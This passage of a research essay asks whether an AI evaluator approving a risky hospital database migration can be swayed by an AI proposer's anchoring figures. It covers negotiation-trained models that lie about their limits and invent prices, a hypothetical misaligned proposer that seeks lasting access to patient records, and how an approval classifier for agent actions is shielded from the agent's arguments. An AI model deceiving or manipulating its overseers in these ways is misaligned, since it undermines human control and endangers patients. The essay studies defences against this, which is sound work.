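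Jhang tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models answered factual questions after seeing a number that was either one and a half times the true value or two thirds of it. Some prompts attributed the number to a random generator, and others attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved only slightly towards the random numbers. So did the open model gpt-oss-120b, with an average index of 0.04, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B followed them almost completely, with an index of 0.95. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

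These results are reassuring about random numbers but less informative about a proposer's estimate. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many questions correctly that Jhang dropped their anchoring results from the formal tests. But the true risk of a migration that hasn't happened yet is unknown to any evaluator. The figures attributed to a reliable source are a better comparison, and the models did not respond to those uniformly.

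Confidence, rather than knowledge, may protect a model from anchoring. Owusu and Feldman (2026) studied versions of Llama and Qwen and found that models with a strong initial belief resisted anchors equally well whether the belief was right or wrong. An AI evaluator that ignores the proposer's figure of 2 per cent might therefore just be confident in a bad estimate of its own.

Owusu and Feldman also found that high anchors had a stronger effect than low ones. This may help the hospital when a proposer understates the risk with a low figure, but the proposer could describe the same plan as having a 98 per cent chance of success, which makes the favourable figure high. No one has tested whether high anchors would still have the stronger effect with this change of wording.

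Older and smaller models show a weaker pull on average. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, adapted the experiment with the rigged wheel for six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. The questions asked what share of United Nations members were Asian, French-speaking and so on. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that each model gave to every percentage from 0 to 100. Replacing an anchor of 10 with one of 65 raised the expected answer by a median of 7.17 points across the six models. That is a weight of about 0.13, compared with 0.36 for people in the original experiment, though the questions were different. The direction of the effect mostly held with other pairs of anchors 55 points apart, but its size varied widely between models and questions.

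### Labels that judges don't mention

A proposer can attach a source to its plan as well as a figure. In *The Silent Judge*, Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two responses in 200 pairs, half of them long answers to questions and half creative writing. They labelled each response with a type of author or a date and changed nothing else. Both judges most favoured responses attributed to an expert, then those attributed to a human, a language model and an unknown author, in that order. They also preferred responses dated 2025 to those dated 1950. The effects were larger for GPT-4o and for creative writing.

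The judges' written reasons almost never mentioned the labels and referred to the quality of the content instead. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) similarly concluded, from a broader set of cues, that judges' decisions are often consistent but rest on reasons they don't acknowledge. So if the hospital checked its AI evaluator's report for anchoring, it might find a sensible discussion of the backups and the rehearsal and no mention of the 2 per cent.

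Preferring an expert's work can be reasonable, because experts usually write better answers, but anyone can add the label. A plan labeled as a language model's work might start at a disadvantage, which an AI proposer could remove by saying that a senior database engineer had reviewed the plan. The hospital can check that claim with the engineer, but it can't check a bare risk estimate that way.

### When models receive offers

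In bargaining, a model has to respond to a figure from someone with an obvious interest in the result. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI assistants shopped for customers and AI agents sold on behalf of restaurants and building contractors. The assistants chose the business that sent the first proposal in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and rarely chose the third. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent of the time.

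Nothing suggests that the first offer changed how the assistants judged later ones, so this isn't anchoring in the sense used here, although Bansal and colleagues describe it as anchoring on the first proposal. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time, without waiting for another. When three identical businesses differed only in their order in a list of search results, the leading models chose each about equally often. This suggests the problem was stopping too early rather than a preference for whatever came first.

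Stopping early does little harm if the offers are equally good. It does more harm when a better plan would have arrived an hour later, and a proposer that always submits first could benefit from early stopping without understating anything. Resisting cruder tactics does not protect a model from this. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by fake awards, invented reviews and false warnings about competitors, yet it was one of the two models that always took the first proposal in some conditions.

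In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a Qwen3 model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. The researchers randomly varied how important each term was to each side. Across 123 sales of a saloon car, the final price depended strongly on the first price either side proposed and only weakly on how important price was to the buyer or the seller.

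When Cosentino and colleagues gave one side a ranked summary of the other's priorities, the model's reasoning reflected those priorities accurately, but it didn't use them to get a better deal. Sellers who knew what the buyer wanted ended up slightly worse off than sellers who didn't. The researchers conclude that opening anchors largely determined the agreements. An AI evaluator might likewise work out that the proposer wants approval and still fail to use that knowledge.

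However, the models chose their own opening prices, so a link between the first price and the last doesn't prove that one caused the other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) shows how misleading such a link can be. In its negotiations, a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a payment. The buyer knew whether demand would be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), and the seller knew only that the two were equally likely.

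The opening and final quantities had a correlation of 0.911 when the buyer opened, but only 0.164 when the seller did. This difference is better explained by the information in buyers' openings than by a general effect of opening figures, which should have appeared with sellers' openings too. Buyers opened at an average of 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low. These were close to the right quantities, so both sides had good reason to settle near them. Sellers opened at about 60 whatever the demand, so the final quantity had to move towards the right one for the actual demand, which the buyer knew.

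The low correlation of 0.164 doesn't rule out anchoring, though. If sellers nearly always opened near 60, their openings varied little, and the correlation would be low even if every opening pulled the final quantity part of the way towards it. When sellers opened, the opening payment, which has more to do with dividing the profit, had a correlation of 0.381 with the final payment. But going first brought almost no advantage overall. Buyers got 54.1 per cent of the joint profit when they opened and 52.8 per cent when they didn't.

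A proposer's risk figure raises the same problem. If the evaluator's verdicts correlate with the proposer's figures, the evaluator may be anchored, or both the figures and the verdicts may reflect the real risk. Telling these apart requires changing the figure while keeping the plan the same.

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, did this with the price of a camera. The seller opened at either $550 or $520, and three older Gemini models played the buyer:

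| Buyer | Average price after $550 | Average price after $520 | Share of the $30 difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | 0.18 |

These shares are similar to those for the people who imagined selling a bicycle. The comparison is rough, because Oh and colleagues give no margin of error for the averages, and a $30 gap is small enough for chance to matter. As with the bicycle, the opening price may have been evidence of what the other side would accept. When the buyer made the first offer instead, the two Pro models paid less than in either of the other conditions, while Flash paid slightly more.

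Newer models may use opening offers more deliberately. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between models from different companies, Gemini 3 Pro typically asked for 82 to 92 per cent of the joint profit in its first offer. It ended up with 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller, the best results of the three flagship models in both roles. Against a copy of itself, it got about half. Liang and Xu think that an opponent that opens just as aggressively cancels the advantage. The models also differed in how readily they conceded, so the opening offers may not fully explain these results.

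## Do language models learn to anchor when it pays?

Many language models make little use of strategic anchors until they are trained to negotiate. Rewarding them for better deals can quite quickly teach them to use anchors, even though nobody tells them to open low.

### Openings before negotiation training

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house with copies of themselves, 100 times each. The asking price was $240,000. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. When selling, three of the four models often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions. Two of the models typically sold at exactly $225,000, while people in the same situation settled at about $230,000.

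The models seem tougher as buyers, since all four started at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could take. They may have repeated a number from their prompt, though, because the buyer's instructions in a related version of the game give $225,000 as its target. The starting points are also estimates, taken from a curve fitted to each negotiator's offers. The study's human buyers appear to start slightly higher than its human sellers, which would be odd for real opening offers.

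*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, gives more direct evidence of weak openings. The buyer in its simulated marketplace was a model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, the model revealed its budget or highest price in 62 per cent of its opening messages. Its average opening offer was 96 per cent of the most it could pay.

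Stronger models can already do better. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models. The most successful model opened far above its cost when selling, then conceded enough to close the deal. It captured the largest share of the gains and reached the most deals. A capable proposer may therefore need no special training to use an anchor.

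### A buyer rewarded for what it saves

The clearest account of a model learning to anchor comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products taken from Amazon listings. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, which the software stopped from selling below cost. Each product came with a budget for the buyer (B) and a cost for the seller (C), and neither side knew the other's number. If they agreed on a price P, the buyer's reward was

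reward = (B − P) / |B − C|

With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, the buyer earned 0 for paying $50, 0.5 for paying $40 and 1 for paying $30. It earned 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget. For some products the cost was higher than the budget, so the buyer did best to walk away. The training method compared eight attempts at each product and made the model more likely to repeat what it had done in the better attempts.

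Training ran for 60 steps of 512 negotiations each, and Liu and colleagues divide it into four phases. In the first 12 steps, the buyer learned to make much lower opening offers, and its share of the possible savings rose. Between steps 12 and 20 it went too far, and the seller kept refusing its offers. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point. The buyer responded by raising its opening offers a little, and the deal rate recovered. From about step 30 it lowered them again, but around 90 per cent of negotiations still ended in a deal.

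Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement in the last phase to persuasion, because the buyer had become better at keeping the seller talking. But they report no test in which the trained buyer made the same offers without the messages, so better-timed concessions might explain some of the improvement.

The hospital model assumes that the proposer knows the evaluator's credibility limit. This buyer started with no information about the seller's tolerance and found it by making offers extreme enough to cause deadlock, then moderating them. A proposer trained against an evaluator, or against a good imitation of one, could find the evaluator's limit in the same way.

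One pair of conversations shows how the buyer's approach changed with training. The product was a cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget was $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, it offered $56, said that this was its maximum, and captured none of the possible savings. The trained buyer opened at $10, and the seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer tried $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher." The seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79 per cent of the possible savings.

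The seller could not have accepted $10, because that was less than half its cost. The offer could help the buyer only by influencing the seller, as a strategic anchor does. The buyer's claim that it could go no higher was false, because it had another $26 to spend.

However, the trained buyer may have taken its $10 offer for the cologne from its instructions. They included a sample reply in which a buyer offers $10 for a $15 apple and says it is tight on budget, and the trained buyer also said it was "really tight on budget". Training may have taught it to reuse that reply, though the untrained buyer had the same instructions and opened at $50.

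The improvement carried over to 128 products that the buyer had not seen in training:

| Buyer | Share of savings captured when a deal closed | Deals reached | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | 0.24 | 73% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 after training | 0.84 | 92% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.44 | 92% | 0.40 |

The trained buyer did less well when GPT-5.4 was the seller, earning an average reward of 0.408 and reaching a deal in only 75 per cent of negotiations. GPT-5.4 as the buyer reached a deal in 91 per cent but earned an average of only 0.182. Liu and colleagues also give 0.408 as the trained buyer's share of the savings in completed deals. If failed negotiations earned nothing, the two figures can't both be right, because an average reward of 0.408 would imply a share of about 0.54 in completed deals.

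The seller's firmness limited the trained buyer more than the seller's intelligence did. When the original seller had instructions to refuse almost every offer, the buyer reached a deal only 40 per cent of the time and captured 13 per cent of the savings. An evaluator who is willing to refuse repeatedly might limit a trained proposer in the same way, provided she doesn't rely on the proposer's figures to decide when to refuse.

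### What imitation taught and what reward added

Liu and colleagues used reward alone. Hua and colleagues first had their model imitate examples of bargaining and then applied reinforcement learning, which lets the two effects be compared. In one of their games, based on Craigslist adverts, the buyer has a private target price below the listed price. The table applies the study's average offers to an item listed at $275 with a target of $209:

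| Training | Opening offer | Second | Third | Fourth | Openings below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 | 3% |
| Imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 | 71% |
| Imitation, then reward | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 | 78% |

Imitation accounts for most of the change in openings. It also cut the share of messages in which the buyer revealed its target, from 53 per cent before training to 1 per cent afterwards. Reward then lowered the opening further, slowed the concessions that followed, and made the buyer more likely to use phrases such as "final offer".

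Reward alone did not work in this game because the untrained model rarely opened below its target, so reinforcement learning had almost no low openings to reinforce. Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to open low without imitation, perhaps because it was a larger model or because the apple example had shown it a low opening. A proposer would probably have examples to learn from, since funding bids and business cases are full of flattering estimates. A model that has learned to imitate them may already produce such figures often enough for a reward to strengthen the tendency.

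Some of what the buyer learned was dishonest. The share of its messages that referred to market prices rose from 4 to 30 per cent after imitation. The game gave it no information about comparable items, so it had made up some of these references. Hua and colleagues count this as a flaw.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues trained agents to divide up books, hats and balls, and found that some feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could concede it later. A proposer could likewise ask for a permission it doesn't need and then give it up, and might benefit if the evaluator felt the same sense of obligation as the participants in the zoo experiment.

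Training can improve a seller's deals even if the seller rarely opens with specific terms. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained language models of four sizes to act as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. Before training, the sellers usually began with pleasantries. At the higher of the two main training rates, the largest seller learned to name specific terms in its first message 99.7 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent. Its final deals were somewhat less favourable to it than those opening terms. But the seller that improved most, a much smaller one, opened with terms in only 21 per cent of negotiations. Tabacof and Joglekar say they can't tell whether the openings caused any of the gains.

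### Do the tactics transfer?

A developer might train a model to haggle and later ask it to write plans, so it matters whether the habit carries over to other tasks. Hua and colleagues trained separate copies of their model on six games and tested each copy on all six, scoring results from 0 to 1. Training on the Craigslist game raised the score in the marketplace game from 0.17 to 0.49, about half of what training on the marketplace itself achieved. Training on the marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50, compared with 0.58 for direct training.

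Both of those games are about price. On the other four, which involved dividing supplies, agreeing on a job contract and scheduling a meeting, the Craigslist-trained model scored slightly worse on average than the untrained one. Scores don't directly show whether the model tried to anchor in the new games, because they don't record its opening offers. Still, these results give little reason to expect that learning to haggle over second-hand goods would teach a model to understate the risk of a database migration.

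Whether a tactic works can also depend on the other party. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest seller against GPT models at an unusually high learning rate, and it came to open with terms 94 per cent of the time. Its score improved by 0.112 against a newer GPT model but did not improve against Claude Sonnet 5. A proposer could similarly learn what one evaluator tolerates and fail with another. However, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* that a seller which learned price anchoring while dealing with several buyers at once also did well against unfamiliar buyers with different negotiating styles.

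### From a better price to an approval

A brief search found no study that trains a proposer on an evaluator's approval and measures how its stated figures change. Whether the bargaining results apply to approval therefore depends on how similar the two rewards are.

The closest evidence concerns stated confidence. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a kind of evaluator that scores answers by what people are likely to prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that all the reward models it tested favoured answers that stated high confidence, and that models trained on human feedback consistently overstated their confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Emphatic statements scored only 0.82, so the model penalised hedging more than it rewarded emphasis. Human raters also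 disliked hedging.

Expressing high confidence in a plan amounts to stating a low risk, so this kind of training could lead a model to state lower risks or leave out the upper end of an honest range. But these reward models scored answers to questions, not whether a plan was safe enough to approve.

As in the bargaining experiments, a proposer rewarded for approval could state any figure. But approval is all or nothing, while the buyer earned a little more for every dollar it saved. This seems to weaken the incentive to anchor, because once the evaluator's estimate is below the threshold, the proposer gains nothing by pushing it lower.

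All-or-nothing rewards could nevertheless focus the training on anchoring. Liu and colleagues' method learns from differences between several attempts at the same task, so the proposer would learn nothing from a plan if every attempt won approval or every attempt failed. It would learn only from plans with mixed results, which are mostly those near the threshold, where a low figure can change the verdict. If only a plan's presentation varied between attempts, training could improve only the presentation.

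A proposer that can also change its plan can earn the reward honestly. The buyer lost money whenever it conceded, but a proposer rewarded only for approval loses nothing by making its plan safer. Bergemann and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained two Qwen3 models. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but lost some of the extra share, which the researchers attribute to the design of the reward.

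Approval training might similarly teach a proposer to give way, which would be good for the hospital. The proposer will probably learn whichever behaviour is easier, and writing "2 per cent" is much easier than removing a dangerous step. In the earlier experiment, approval rose while correct answers became rarer, which suggests that training can favour the easier behaviour.

A misaligned proposer is more like the trained buyer, because it has something to protect. If it wants lasting access to patient records, it can't give up that access to win approval, so it has more reason to try to sway the evaluator's judgment.

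A stated risk of 2 per cent also differs from an offer of $10 because it is a factual claim. The offer isn't a lie, and hagglers expect such offers. Training in honesty might therefore stop a model from understating a risk even if the model would make a low bid. That training did not stop the buyers from lying about their limits or inventing market prices, but they were under instructions to get the lowest price they could, in games where bluffing is normal. None of these studies tested what the same models would do if someone asked them for an honest estimate.

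All of the trained models also faced other language models, which may be easier or harder to influence than people. Bergemann and colleagues describe an older system, by Green and Plunkett (2022), whose agents learned from records of human negotiations on eBay. These agents did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. They exchanged only prices, so they could persuade only through their offers and the timing of them.

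## Does hiding the proposer's claims protect the evaluator?

Blind assessment hides the proposer's figure from the evaluator, so the figure can't pull her estimate. If somebody at the hospital deletes "2 per cent" from the migration plan before she reads it, the anchoring weight (w) for that figure is zero, and the highest risk that can pass in the earlier example falls from 12.4 per cent to 10 per cent. She doesn't have to resist the figure, which warnings and step-by-step reasoning have not reliably helped people or models to do.

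### What the hospital can hide

Besides the risk figure, the hospital could remove the plan's rationale, the verdicts of earlier evaluators and the names of whoever wrote or endorsed the plan. It could also hide the order in which rival plans arrived by holding them until a deadline and then shuffling them.

If four evaluators have already refused a plan, hiding their verdicts means a fifth can judge it on its merits, but it also gives the proposer a fifth independent chance at approval. Someone other than the evaluator should therefore count the attempts.

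The evaluator still has to see the plan, which the proposer also wrote. The proposer can call a step "safe clean-up", hide the one irreversible step among seven routine ones, or leave out a danger. In the model, these choices change s, the estimate the evaluator reaches without the figure, so setting w to zero doesn't remove their effect. A proposer that expected the hospital to cut its rationale might also move its arguments into the names of the steps.

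Blinding also doesn't remove the proposer's agenda control, as in the earlier budget example. If every plan on offer gives the system lasting access to patient records, hiding the rationale won't add a plan without that access.

### Fingerprint experts who knew the background

Forensic scientists have studied what an expert should and shouldn't know before making a comparison. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience, who had agreed to be tested without knowing when. A colleague showed each expert two prints and said they were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing case. In fact, each expert was shown a pair that they themselves had declared a match in a real investigation about five years earlier. The experts were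 told to ignore the background and look only at the prints. Three now called their pair a definite non-match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one still called it a match.

Five people is a very small sample, and the false story was strong. The study also had no comparison group of experts who reviewed their old cases without a story, so some of the five might have changed their minds anyway. Another early experiment found a smaller effect. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

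Some evidence is more favourable to experts. *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009) found that background information made fingerprint specialists more reluctant to declare a match, and that it affected laypeople more strongly. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025) that experience doesn't reduce bias and can increase it. But bias extends beyond fingerprints. Cooper and Meterko's systematic review, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias.

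A suspect's confession is irrelevant to whether two prints look alike, so a laboratory can permanently withhold it from the examiner without losing anything. But the proposer's rationale is relevant to the risk that the evaluator has to judge. When information is both relevant and biasing, forensic scientists instead delay giving it to the examiner.

### Staged disclosure

The procedure is called linear sequential unmasking. In the version proposed by Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, it works like this for a fingerprint:

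1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene on its own and documents what she sees.
2. She records how confident she is in each part of that analysis.
3. Only then does she see the suspect's print and compare the two.
4. She may revise her first analysis, but only within limits, and she documents every change.

An earlier version allowed unlimited changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues object that documenting a biased change makes it visible without preventing it. They don't want to forbid changes, because the suspect's print may reveal a real oversight. They suggest capping the number of changes, or letting the examiner add to her analysis but not delete from it. Under a third suggestion, she could freely revise anything she had marked as doubtful, but would need a blind review by a colleague to change anything she had marked as certain.

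*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that covers all the information an expert receives. The expert starts with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, Dror says jurors should hear an audio recording before they read its transcript, because the transcript would shape what they expect to hear.

The hospital's evaluator could read the steps and the rehearsal log first, then the rationale, and the risk figure last. To add a limit on revisions to the model, suppose she may lower her estimate by more than 1 point after seeing the proposer's case only if a second evaluator who hasn't seen it agrees. The riskiest plan she can approve alone then has a risk of 11 per cent instead of 12.4. The limit would also prevent her from lowering her estimate by 4 points on her own when the rationale contained a good reason to do so. Dror and colleagues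 propose their limits in a letter to a journal and report no trial of them, so it isn't clear how strict the limits should be.

### Second readers in medicine

Breast screening provides much larger numbers. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two arrangements in 1,119,191 women. The last row of the table follows from their counts of recalls and cancers:

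| | Second reader blinded | Second reader informed |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader disagrees with a first reader's recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Recalls that found no cancer, per 1,000 | 30.8 | 33.0 |

Blinding was associated with about two fewer false alarms per 1,000 women and slightly more cancers found, though the gain in cancers could be chance. But first readers, whom nobody could have influenced, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09 per cent against 5.35), so the centres must have differed in other ways. However, the six centres that used both blinded and unblinded second readers showed a similar reduction in recalls.

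In a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite, blinding raised the share of cancers that screening caught from 76 to 83 per cent, but it also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. One type rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens and another from 4.7 to 5.9. The Dutch programme had no arbitration, whereas in England a third reader or a group settled each disagreement. Blinding produces more disagreements, and its value seems to depend on having somebody to resolve them.

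The proposer's 2 per cent is a reassuring claim, and the English data show no sign that reassurance sways the second reader. When the first reader saw no reason to recall a woman attending for the first time, the second reader recalled her about 2.3 per cent of the time, whether or not the first reader's verdict was hidden. However, the verdict is "no recall" for about 95 per cent of women, so a second reader who sees it learns little beyond what she already expected.

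Skin pathology is a better test, because the first opinion could be more or less severe than the evaluator expected. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 149 specialists diagnosed skin biopsies and later re-examined the same slides, this time knowing a colleague's diagnosis. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) reports that this swayed them in both directions, making them 52 per cent more likely to give a more severe diagnosis if the colleague's was more severe, and 38 per cent more likely to give a milder one if the colleague's was milder.

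According to the University of Washington, some doctors moved from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one, and the influence extended to doctors who had said other people's diagnoses did not affect them at all. All of them had already judged the same slides unaided, so judging independently first did not fully protect them when they were free to change their diagnoses later. The trial used colleagues' diagnoses that differed from the doctors' own, so it can't show how often knowing the first opinion improves an ordinary second opinion.

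### AI evaluators that see less

Language models that review code have a similar weakness. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found across six models that the way an author presents a change can override the change's content when the model looks for security flaws.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an approval system designed around this concern. Claude Code originally asked the user by default before running a command, and users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. In "auto mode", which became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, a second model approves or blocks the riskier commands instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The software removes everything the agent writes about those actions, "so the agent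 can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". It also removes the contents of files and web pages, mainly because an attacker could have planted instructions there.

Anthropic tried two alternatives. When the classifier could read the agent's messages and the file contents, it was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When it saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The first result is the most direct evidence that hiding an AI proposer's explanations helps, but it isn't conclusive, because the messages and file contents were restored together and Anthropic gives no figures for the difference. Anthropic also suggests that a shorter record may simply be easier to read.

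The chosen version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misinterpreted the user's own words as consent, an error that hiding the agent's arguments didn't prevent.

Blinding also deprived the classifier of some useful information. If the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of synthetic attacks the classifier missed then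 fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The software can check such facts directly, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's claims about them.

### Judging by results

An evaluator could go further by ignoring the proposer's account and judging what actually happened. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an AI agent that edited a web app to attract more sign-ups. Simulated users, which the agent could not reach, determined how many sign-ups each version got. The experiment varied only the evaluator, which accepted or rejected each edit.

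The first evaluator took the agent's word. The second was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, with instructions to reject by default. The third accepted an edit only if simulated sign-ups rose. The app started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups:

| What the evaluator relied on | Unhelpful edits accepted | Helpful edits accepted | Final sign-ups |
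|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's word | 100% | 100% | 76.7 |
| Agent's summary and the files | 40% | 63% | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 |

The agent described all 54 of its edits as improvements, but 56 per cent of them had no effect or did harm. The perfect scores in the last row follow from that evaluator's rule, so the second row is the informative one. It covers only 18 edits, because the pilot had three runs of six edits for each evaluator.

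The experiment doesn't show what hiding the agent's summary would have achieved, since no evaluator read the files without it. Two results suggest it would have achieved little. First, the stronger model refused more than a third of the helpful edits, which looks more like ignorance of how users behave than like gullibility. Hiding the summary would remove a source of error, but it wouldn't supply that missing knowledge. Second, the same model accepted no unhelpful edits on another task, even though it still read the agent's summary. Success on that task meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as having exactly three steps.

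Results can also mislead an evaluator. When the agent removed the email confirmation step, simulated sign-ups rose, and the third evaluator's rule rewarded the change. The stronger model had refused it on the grounds that it would only add unverified accounts. If the hospital approved any migration that copied every record correctly in rehearsal, it would likewise miss a step that gave the system lasting access to those records.

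In three further runs with the third evaluator, Park and Choi hid the sign-up numbers from the agent and showed it only whether each edit had passed. The final result was about as good (110.0). The hospital might therefore be able to keep its evaluator's estimates secret without making the results much worse, and this would make it harder for a proposer to search for the figure that wins approval.

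Developers sometimes adopt blinding without measuring its effect. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for questions that AI meeting assistants answer badly. The system hides the meeting transcript from the model that plans which kinds of question to try, so that striking details can't anchor the model's choices. Replacing this planner with random choices cut the share of questions that exposed a failure from 7.1 to 2.9 per cent, which shows that planning helped. But none of the six configurations compared gives the planner the transcript, so the results don't show whether hiding it helped.

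### What the evaluator loses

A rationale may contain the fact that should decide the case, such as that the database supplier keeps a copy of deleted tables for 30 days. An evaluator who doesn't know this may think that deleting the old tables is the most dangerous step. In the earlier example, the proposer's stated figure of 7 per cent moved her estimate from 12 to 10 and got a bad plan approved. If the true risk is 7 per cent, the same shift brings her closer to the truth and gets a good plan approved. Blinding prevents both outcomes, so it is worth doing only if the proposer's claims would do more harm by misleading her than good by informing her.

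Hiding the proposer's claims can also keep bad news from the evaluator. An honest proposer might use its rationale to warn that two of the tables contain duplicate patient numbers, and an evaluator who never read it could approve a plan she would otherwise have sent back.

Forensic scientists have debated whether examiners should see background information. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* notes a persistent view that it makes examiners more accurate. The paper contrasts this view with a model by Thompson, in which irrelevant information lowers the examiner's threshold for declaring a match and can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. That is a good reason to hide a confession from a fingerprint examiner, but it doesn't settle whether to hide a proposer's rationale from an evaluator when the rationale is relevant.

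Full blinding suits small, frequent decisions in which a wrong refusal does little harm. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a harmless command, the agent usually finds another way, and the software calls in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A wrongly refused migration could set the hospital back by months. Staged disclosure is slower but suits a large decision like that better, because the evaluator eventually sees everything. Its weak point is the last stage, when she sees the figure and the arguments and only the limits on revision protect her estimate from their influence.

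A third option is to pass on only the claims that somebody can check. The evaluator would see the statement that the supplier keeps a copy for 30 days, with the contract attached, but not "2 per cent" or "low-risk". The evidence from AI systems favours this approach, since Anthropic's classifier improved when it received checkable facts, and Park and Choi's stronger model wrongly accepted nothing when it could verify success itself. Some honest information that nobody can verify would be lost, such as an engineer's unease about one of the steps. Someone other than the evaluator should do the filtering, because it requires reading the full rationale.

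The proposer could still choose which true claims to offer, and eight reassuring facts can mislead as well as a low risk figure can. The evaluator can reduce this problem by writing down the facts she wants before she sees the proposer's selection. Once she has those facts, she could read the rationale under the limits of staged disclosure. The risk figure would then add little, unless the proposer has a long record of accurate ones.

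## Do independent estimates and independent alternatives protect the evaluator?

Even with staged disclosure, the evaluator eventually sees the proposer's figure. She can resist it better if she has her own reasons to doubt it, an estimate she has already recorded, or a rival plan.

### Arguing against the figure

Negotiators can cancel the effect of an opponent's first offer by concentrating on information that conflicts with it. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which whichever side made the first offer got the better deal. This advantage disappeared when the side receiving the offer focused on the opponent's alternatives if the talks failed (in the first experiment), the worst price the opponent would accept, known as the reservation price (in the second), or its own target (in the third). The effects appeared both face to face and by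 email.

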